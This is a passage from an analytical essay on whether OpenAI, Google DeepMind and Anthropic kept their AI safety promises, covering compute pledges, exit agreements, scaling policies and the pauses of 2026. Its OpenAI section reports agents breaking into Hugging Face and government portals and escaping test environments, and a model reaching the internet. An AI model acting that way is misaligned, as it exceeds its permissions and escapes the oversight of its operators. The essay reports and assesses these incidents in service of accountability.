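The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the directors who took over. In March 2024 the new directors published a summary, but not the full review. According to the summary, Altman was removed because of a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, and his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new directors had a reason to prefer this account because they had already decided to work with Altman, but it agrees with Toner's on the main point. For two of the directors who removed him, effective altruism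 probably had more influence on how much damage they were willing to risk than on why they acted.

Altman came back within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who had changed sides. Microsoft offered to hire them. Many staff were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and might have collapsed without Altman. The board made its position worse by refusing to explain itself. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

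The crisis briefly tested another old promise. In 2019 OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing. That weekend the directors approached Dario Amodei about a merger with Anthropic, and he turned them down.

The nonprofit's board had the legal control that OpenAI had promised, but in practice it could not remove the chief executive against the wishes of the staff and the largest investor, because they could take the company's value elsewhere.

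### What did the nonprofit keep?

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit should hold shares in the business but no longer control it. Former employees, charities and Musk objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, had the power to challenge the change. In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned the plan to end the nonprofit's control. Built In's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Era Begins. Can It Stay True to Its Mission?* attributes the retreat to "fierce backlash". Both attorneys general approved the revised version.

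The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. These are real powers, and the Foundation has them largely because public officials insisted. However, all but one of its first directors also sat on the company's board, which weakens the Foundation's oversight because they are mostly supervising themselves.

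OpenAI's mission no longer clearly comes first outside safety decisions. In 2019 the company ranked it above investors' returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the company must advance its mission and consider everyone with an interest in the company, so that "mission and commercial success advance together". This wording doesn't cover conflicts between the two, which the 2019 documents were written to address.

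OpenAI also changed the description of its mission in its tax filings. In the filing for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, it was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The removal of the words about financial return matters more than the removal of "safely", which critics emphasized, because by then OpenAI needed to generate a return. The wording without "safely" comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which discusses safety at length.

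### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. It gave the team four years and promised to use 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" on the problem. A promise like this should separate sincere companies from insincere ones, because the chips the team used could not also train or run products.

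In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a four-year effort led by its new Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. People familiar with the team told *Fortune* in May 2024 that it never received anything close to that share, and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. By then, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it, less than a year after announcing it.

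OpenAI said in a letter to five senators that summer that the 20% was always meant for safety work throughout the company, not for one team. That is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, in which OpenAI offered the computing power specifically for superintelligence alignment. "Safety work" is also a very broad category. It could include a filter that stops ChatGPT from insulting customers, which the company would need anyway.

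Even if OpenAI had fully kept the promise, it would have amounted to less than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing capacity the company had "secured to date" in July 2023. By OpenAI's own figures, its capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 capacity.

OpenAI has never published a breakdown of what it spent, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. On the available evidence, it broke the promise as most people understood it and has since defended a looser version that nobody can check.

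### Silence in exchange for shares

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported in May 2024 that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise itself secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many made up most of their wealth.

Altman replied that he had not known about the threat and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take them back. Altman may have signed the documents without reading them carefully, so they don't prove that he lied. To its credit, OpenAI removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises within days of the first report, but it acted only after the terms were exposed.

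The threat of losing shares could keep people quiet without OpenAI ever carrying it out, so the company's defence that it never took anyone's shares doesn't show that the threat had no effect. The agreements also make OpenAI's other promises harder to judge, because the people most likely to know about a broken one stood to lose a great deal of money by speaking out. The computing dispute became public in the same month as the exit terms.

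### Google's ethics board and its weapons pledge

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to the founders' requests to keep their technology out of military use and to set up an ethics and safety board to oversee it. Google never publicly named the board's members. The board reportedly met once, in 2015, at Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk was a member, and a few months later he announced OpenAI as a competitor.

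DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for more legal independence, including a structure that would give directors from outside Google a say over AGI. Google ended those talks in 2021 and has instead relied on review committees made up of company employees. In 2016, DeepMind set up a panel of outside reviewers for its health work. The panel published critical reports, but it closed after Google took over the health team.

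DeepMind's founders seem to have sincerely wanted what they asked for, since they kept asking for seven years. But they had sold the company, and no outsider could enforce the agreement for them.

Google's weapons pledge came out of a dispute over Project Maven, the company's drone work for the Pentagon. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against the project. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, which said it would not build certain things, including surveillance that violated international norms and weapons. It said at the time that it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas.

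The pledge seems to have limited what Google did. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also admitted it lacked some certifications it needed, so it may have given up a contract it was unlikely to win. Still, the pledge was more than ethics washing in the strict sense, at least for a few years.

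Google removed the list in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They also wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google now promises to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, a standard that permits many weapons.

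Google's change of mind about military work is only weak evidence of honest learning, because it also opened a large market. Many people sincerely changed their minds about such work after Russia invaded Ukraine. But competition between countries was not new in 2025, and by then Google's rivals were winning military work. OpenAI had removed its own ban on "military and warfare" uses a year earlier.

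### What the scorecards measure

A few famous broken promises can make any company look bad, so it helps to check all the promises of a given kind. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* checked the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, while Anthropic scored 80% and Google 76.7%. The average was 53%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%.

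The gap between OpenAI and Google is two questions out of 30. The two people who scored each answer disagreed about 24% of the time, or on roughly seven questions per company, before the group settled on a final score. The order of the top three therefore means very little, but their lead over the average is too large to be an accident of scoring.

The researchers measured what companies had disclosed, so a high score also doesn't mean that a company behaved well. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting abuse there. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-made pictures and sound because they didn't produce any. The average score for protecting model weights, the files needed to copy a model, was only 17%, but a company with excellent security might sensibly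 choose not to disclose it.

Only Google and Inflection, a smaller company, earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which bears directly on the computing pledge. OpenAI did not earn it, although it had the highest score overall.

The newest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers.

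| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

The overall grade is a plain average of the six areas, so a company that publishes a lot can make up for having no convincing plan to prevent a catastrophe. All three labs scored lowest on existential safety, which covers the danger that OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders gave as a reason for starting their companies.

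The reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's leadership could overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. DeepMind's founders had asked for such a body twelve years earlier.

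The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. It organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and companies gain credit in the index for endorsing its statement against building superintelligence and for answering its survey. The institute chose the reviewers and let them weigh the indicators in each area as they liked. It acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true, and it also acknowledges that safety culture is hard to observe. A company where engineers feel free to stop a dangerous experiment could get the same grade as one where they don't.

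Neither scorecard includes the cap on profits, the exit agreements or the fifth of computing power among the promises to check. The index also stops at 3 June 2026, so it misses everything OpenAI did that summer and autumn.

### OpenAI stops some of its own work

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Over the next three months, OpenAI interrupted its work at least four times.

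| What OpenAI did | What came before |
|---|---|
| July: suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks | Failures that its tests had missed |
| August: announced a two-week pause in some training | The break-in at Hugging Face, and signs that a new model, Astra, was a dangerously good hacker |
| 20 September to 1 October: stopped training and testing its most capable models | A research model found a way onto the internet |
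| 28 September: held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |

The first of these appears in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes how the model's persistence gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. The August measures were larger. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model's development because of the model's hacking ability.

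No regulator ordered any of the pauses, so they were legally voluntary. The Future of Life Institute had complained in July that every lab supported a pause only if others stopped too, and that none would go first. A few weeks later, OpenAI stopped part of its training without waiting for its competitors. This partly kept an earlier promise, since its safety policy already required extra safeguards during development of any model with "critical" hacking ability.

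The pauses were also a response to the break-in. OpenAI told reporters that the August measures were "not simply a reaction" to it, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) put it, but the company's announcement begins with the break-in as one of two reasons. Before the break-in, OpenAI had not monitored all training in which models used tools. A company that cared only about money might also have paused, because a second break-in could have brought lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. California sued OpenAI in November anyway, over at least 80 incidents in which the state says agents escaped their test environments.

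OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays" but has not published the total. It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The 2023 pledge had the same percentage, but it was for the Superalignment team's research into how to build future models that wouldn't misbehave, rather than for catching today's models when they do.

OpenAI may have given up less by pausing training than it seems. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. By training less, it could use some of the freed chips to serve customers. That doesn't show that the shortage caused the pauses, and OpenAI had clear safety reasons for them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in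 AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but "neither is stopping".

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra looks like better evidence of sincerity, since the company had a finished product to sell. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent and OpenAI needed to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. But businesses don't want to buy an agent that ignores its permissions, so the bar was partly ordinary quality control. OpenAI also announced the delay the day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House, when it had an obvious reason to look responsible. By 18 November it was publishing safety ratings for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

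### Reporting on itself

By mid-October, OpenAI had also published 19 reports of its agents' misbehaviour. Some are embarrassing, such as those about agents getting into government websites without permission. Few companies publicise such failures, and researchers elsewhere can learn from the reports.

Disclosure was not always prompt, however. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September. Some disclosure is also no longer voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* exists partly to meet California's law on frontier models and the EU's AI Act, and the Californian law requires developers to report serious incidents to the state. OpenAI has gone further by telling the public.

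In late September OpenAI said that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a full "safety case", a structured argument from evidence of the kind used for aircraft and nuclear plants, as an aspiration. OpenAI has since introduced more modest safety reviews, which a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees and again before its public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

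These reviews could be expensive for OpenAI if it applies them strictly, because each one can delay a product. But OpenAI wrote the rules, applies them and can rewrite them, as it did with the cap on profits. Employees can propose incidents for publication, and if colleagues disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. When the institute's experts graded the company in June, OpenAI's leaders could overrule that group.

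## Has Anthropic kept its word, and been open about its ties to effective altruism?

Anthropic has broken its best-known promise, to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, and its leaders have been evasive about effective altruism. But in February 2026 it refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, even though the US government threatened to punish it. In November it also delayed training its next model.

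### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, in September 2023. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon, the policy required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was for the models of the time, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

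No company had published such a policy before. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies, and trace how the exceptions to the promise grew.

| Version | If safeguards weren't ready | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic would pause training or delay release | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a catastrophe |
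| 2.0, October 2024 | It would not train or deploy the model | Another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It made no general promise to pause | It would delay if it had a clear lead, or if all its close competitors had strong safeguards |

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it said were not "hard commitments".

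The two remaining promises to delay apply only to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. They don't cover the most likely situation, in which several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Two labs could both follow Anthropic's rule without ever slowing down. If both had strong safeguards, each would have to keep up with the other. If both had weak safeguards, neither would have promised any delay, and each could say it was waiting for the other.

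Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. In version 3.1, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, as any company can. In version 3.2, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic didn't mention restoring the old promise in its notes on the first three revisions. It lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, as current.

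### Why did Anthropic drop it?

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful lab stopped while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

This may be right, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic already had fast-moving competitors. The people who designed these policies saw the problem then and recommended an exception for it. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before it had to choose.

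Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But these tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time a long laboratory trial finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other labs to act, but an ambiguous result wasn't persuasive.

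Fixed thresholds also give a company an incentive not to declare that it has crossed one. If the declaration means a long pause, everyone who interprets the tests has a reason to find that the model falls just short.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, it removed both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it didn't simply avoid the work. Still, the episode uncomfortably illustrates Anthropic's own argument, because the bad incentive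 may already have been affecting its decisions.

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. He had helped devise such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He wanted them to make companies work hard on safeguards, because missing a published target would be embarrassing, and to give legislators something to copy. He says that getting one company to pause alone was never a main aim.

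Karnofsky thinks this works best when a target is ambitious but achievable. He doubts that Anthropic would have built such strong filters against requests for help with biological weapons without the ASL-3 rules. The next levels seemed to require protecting models from government-backed thieves, and he saw no way to do that within about two years except by pausing, perhaps for years. The research organisation RAND considers the highest of its own security levels "currently not possible". Karnofsky worried that staff who face an impossible target will waste effort on it or satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

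His account is detailed, and he admits several mistakes. He also has a conflict of interest. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and in 2023 he disclosed a financial interest in the company through her.

### Who had relied on it?

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had made a binding commitment. One critic replied that employees had told him this more than a dozen times. When he complained that the company was advancing the frontier of AI, they answered that it had never promised not to, but that he should hold it to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Others said that people had chosen careers partly because of the promise.

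Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in this, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Critics often quote Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. In 2023 he told people who wanted an AI pause that good scaling policies were a necessary first step. He has since said that his case always depended on governments turning such policies into law, which he now thinks is very unlikely.

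*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Mowshowitz, says that Anthropic abandoned commitments, including one "not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous." He notes that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made them.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the third option because they had never expected the company to pause, and because using the exception would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. But they fault Anthropic for not correcting people who thought the promise was binding, and they say a company that thinks only collective action can work should lobby harder for regulation than Anthropic was doing.

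That is a good reason to drop a promise one doesn't intend to keep, but it doesn't help anyone who had already acted on the promise. Anthropic broke the promise as most readers understood it. The change also saved the company from a potentially enormous cost, which makes it somewhat less convincing that the company honestly changed its mind as it learned more.

Anthropic's record on the newer goals is better so far. By April it had launched the ambitious security research projects it had planned. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters in October, almost three months early. It had compared the system with the efforts of outsiders who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. But Anthropic sets these goals itself and judges whether it has met them.

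### The Pentagon's ultimatum

On the day version 3.0 took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave him until the end of the week to change Anthropic's terms. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the armed forces were using Claude on classified networks. Hegseth wanted terms that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved.

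Amodei refused on 26 February, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some of them six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. The designation barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

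Anthropic sued in March. Its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, far more than the contract was worth. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the measures in a preliminary ruling and called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for what the company had said. In another preliminary ruling in April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts while that case continued.

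Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's wording is probably the best evidence in its favour. Hegseth had made his threats before Amodei answered, so the company knew it was risking a serious loss. A company that cared only about revenue could have accepted the wording and relied on existing law to prevent the worst uses.

Anthropic did benefit from refusing. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the two limits. Many of Anthropic's staff had joined because of its principles, and some might have left if it had given in. But these benefits were harder to predict than the punishment, and they would have been small compared with a lasting ban.

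In an internal message that leaked in March, Amodei wrote that OpenAI had cared about placating its employees while Anthropic cared about preventing abuse. This matched the public explanation, although a message to the whole company was not very private. He later apologised for the tone.

The refusal was also narrow. Anthropic kept its word about two uses of Claude, but it had never promised to stay out of wars, and Amodei supported nearly all other military uses. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, objects that the Pentagon relied heavily on the company's technology in its war on Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's deadline. He links Claude to strikes that killed 150 people, 120 of them children. Amodei said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike on a school.

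### Six weeks in November

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable.

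Anthropic slowed down alone without having promised to, nine months after arguing that a careful lab shouldn't promise to stop alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, tried to calculate how much difference the measures would make. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure gives a slightly low estimate. The effect is so small mainly because the company's other research continues during the delay, and the training run can use whatever the researchers have learned by the time it starts in January.

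| Measure | Estimated effect | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later | Gould and Bostock |

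The last two estimates come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which also uses the AI Futures Project's model and so doesn't independently confirm Lifland's figures. Gould and Bostock explain that a waiting period has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates depend on guesses about how AI will speed up its own development, but only a very large error could turn two or three days into the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

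Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14 days, he changed this to 85 km/h.

However, the effect on AI progress is a poor measure of what Anthropic gave up. A delay can be expensive for a company and still do little to slow AI progress, because its competitors keep going. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Researchers like these are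 scarce, and they can't improve the next product while working on safeguards.

The delay is hard to call a sacrifice for shareholders, since Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when trading opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. For a company worth about $1 trillion, that is a paper gain of around $70 billion. The rise shouldn't all be credited to the delay, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat some encryption, and investors may simply have been excited about the technology. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

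The company had other things to gain:

- Better security protects its most valuable property. A thief who copied the weights could use a model that had cost Anthropic a fortune to train.
- OpenAI had interrupted its own training that autumn, so Anthropic was risking less of its lead than it would have a year earlier.
- The company needed to answer its critics. On the day its shares were listed, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against AI that builds better AI, and a few days earlier a coalition had declared that it was not a safe lab.

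Outsiders can't easily check that the pause is real. In a LessWrong discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished training some models and be using its chips for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause would be outrageous enough for an employee to expose it. The risk of exposure is some protection, but an employee would struggle to prove what the company would otherwise have done in December.

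Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. The Pentagon dispute supports this much better than the November delay does. He also writes that the company would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. This resembles the old promise, but has no thresholds or tests and leaves the decision to Anthropic.

### Did its leaders mislead people about racing and regulation?

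In December 2025 Mikhail Samin, who runs a small AI safety nonprofit, published an argument that Anthropic could not be trusted unless its governance changed. He accused its leaders of saying one thing to people worried about AI and then doing another.

One of his main charges is that Anthropic has raced to build more capable AI. Several people came away from early conversations with Amodei believing that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. They included Dustin Moskovitz, an investor in the company, and the writer Gwern Branwen, who understood that it would build powerful models for research but release only those no better than its competitors'. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's best public model on many tests. In a 2023 fundraising document, Anthropic had already predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026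 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

His other main charge concerns regulation. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large models. It wanted the state to punish companies after a catastrophe instead of enforcing detailed safety rules beforehand. In 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark warned that New York's RAISE Act could expose smaller companies to fines of millions of dollars. The bill's sponsor pointed out that it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training.

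Samin also lists changes that Anthropic made to the RSP without drawing attention to them. For example, Anthropic promised in the first version to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, but later dropped that promise. In May 2025, eight days before announcing its first ASL-3 model, it removed the requirement that its security stop theft by the most sophisticated insiders.

His charge about racing rests on memories of private conversations, and no one has produced a written promise. Many Anthropic employees deny that the company made one. Amodei may have described a plan that his listeners took for a commitment. Moskovitz also has a reason to remember being misled, since he would rather not have funded a race. But when several people independently form the same impression, the speaker has usually done something to create it, and Amodei had a strong reason not to correct it while he was raising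 money from people who feared a race.

Anthropic has a much better answer on regulation. It asked for amendments to California's bill, which is a normal part of lawmaking. After legislators made some of them, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed a weaker California law and opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years. In February 2026, it gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation. These positions made it enemies in the White House, and a company that was only pretending to want regulation would have avoided that.

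In his November essay, Amodei went well beyond what Anthropic had accepted in 2024. He wants the government to have the power to block both the release of a dangerous model and its use inside a company. Lifland, who thinks the essay doesn't go far enough, supports this proposal. Samin could fairly say that the company took two years to reach the position many safety advocates had started from, but that criticism is only about timing.

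None of this excuses Clark's warning about small companies, which was wrong about the bill. The complaint about quiet changes is only partly right. Anthropic tends to disclose changes to its policy where a careful reader will find them, though most people won't look there. It disclosed the May 2025 change in its published notes on the policy, and in 2024 it even reported its own minor breaches of the rules, such as finishing one set of tests three days late.

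### "A bit of an outdated term"

In March 2025 *Wired* asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism. She said she was not the expert on it, didn't identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term".

People in the movement were astonished, and some listed the connections, including Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky, early giving pledges by her brother and Amanda Askell, and the company's first donors and trustees. They also pointed to the couple's wedding website, which had described them both as excited about effective altruism.

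Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and that many also came from effective altruism.

These ties count against some of the claims in her answer more than others. It is hard to believe that she knew too little to comment, given whom she had married and worked with. It was also wrong to describe the movement as "outdated", since thousands of people still used the term and attended conferences under that name. But only she can say whether she identifies with it. The wedding website shows what she thought years before FTX collapsed, and many people dropped the label afterwards without giving up the ideas.

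Other points count in her defence. The movement has no formal membership, so nobody can be shown to have lied about joining. Marrying someone doesn't commit a person to his philosophy. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and most of them probably have no connection with effective altruism, so its president would also mislead people if she called it an effective altruist company.

Anthropic says that it doesn't represent AI safety researchers, and many of them agree. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Adler says many researchers he knows think it is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

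Still, *Wired* was asking where the company's ideas and people had come from, and a reader new to the subject would have learned almost nothing from her answer. She could have said, just as briefly and much more honestly, that the movement had influenced many of the founders, that some of them no longer liked the label, and that most employees had nothing to do with it.

### Hiding a good cause

Companies usually manage their reputations by exaggerating their altruism, so it is unusual for one to play down its links to a movement for helping others.

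The effective altruism label became a liability after FTX collapsed, and by 2026 the Trump administration was using it as an insult. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) thinks that some of Anthropic's newly rich employees are effective altruists "hiding in plain sight".

Avoiding the label is therefore very weak evidence about what someone believes. As an invented example, suppose that half of AI executives privately accept the movement's ideas, and that 80% of those who do and 90% of those who don't would avoid the label in an interview. An outsider who hears an executive avoid it should then lower their confidence that the executive accepts the ideas from 50% to 47%. Using the label in public would be much stronger evidence, because doing so now has a downside.

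Anthropic's leaders prefer not to discuss where the company's altruistic ideas came from, and this evasion counts against the theory that its founders took up altruism as a marketing device. If they had, they could have dropped the ideas when effective altruism went out of fashion, and would have had nothing to hide. Instead, Anthropic still publishes a commitment to humanity's long-run future, and anyone can read the document that Askell and Joe Carlsmith wrote for Claude.

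That origin matters to people outside the company. A voter who shares Dan Hendrycks's worry about utilitarians in AI labs would want to know which moral theories influenced the people in charge. A shareholder who wonders whether those people would give up profits for future generations might want to know too. Anthropic's leaders talk openly about existential risk, which some early effective altruists preferred not to discuss in public, but they are vague about the movement.

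A sincere believer may have a stronger reason to do this than a cynic. Someone who thinks Anthropic makes a catastrophe less likely, and that an unpopular label would weaken the company, can easily conclude that a vague answer in a magazine does more good than a frank one. The same reasoning could justify much more serious deception, and outsiders cannot know how far someone who accepts it would go.

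## What do employees' choices and donations show about their motives?

A few people at the labs have given up, or been ready to give up, large sums of money because of their beliefs about AI. Their choices are fairly strong evidence that they are sincere, but much weaker evidence that the thousands of colleagues who stayed are. Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to give away well over $100 billion in shares. By late November 2026, very little of that money could be shown to have reached a charity, partly because most of the owners couldn't sell yet.

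### Nobody has asked them properly

There seem to be no good data on why people work at frontier labs. The 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers measured how dangerous they think the technology is, but a person can fear AI and still work on it for the salary. The effective altruism survey covers the movement's followers, most of whom don't work at a lab.

A 2020 CSET study surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies about working on projects funded by the Pentagon. Most were positive or neutral, and they were more willing if the project had a humanitarian use. The purpose of the work therefore mattered to them, at least in their answers. But the sample was small, the study predates ChatGPT, and it concerned one unusual customer.

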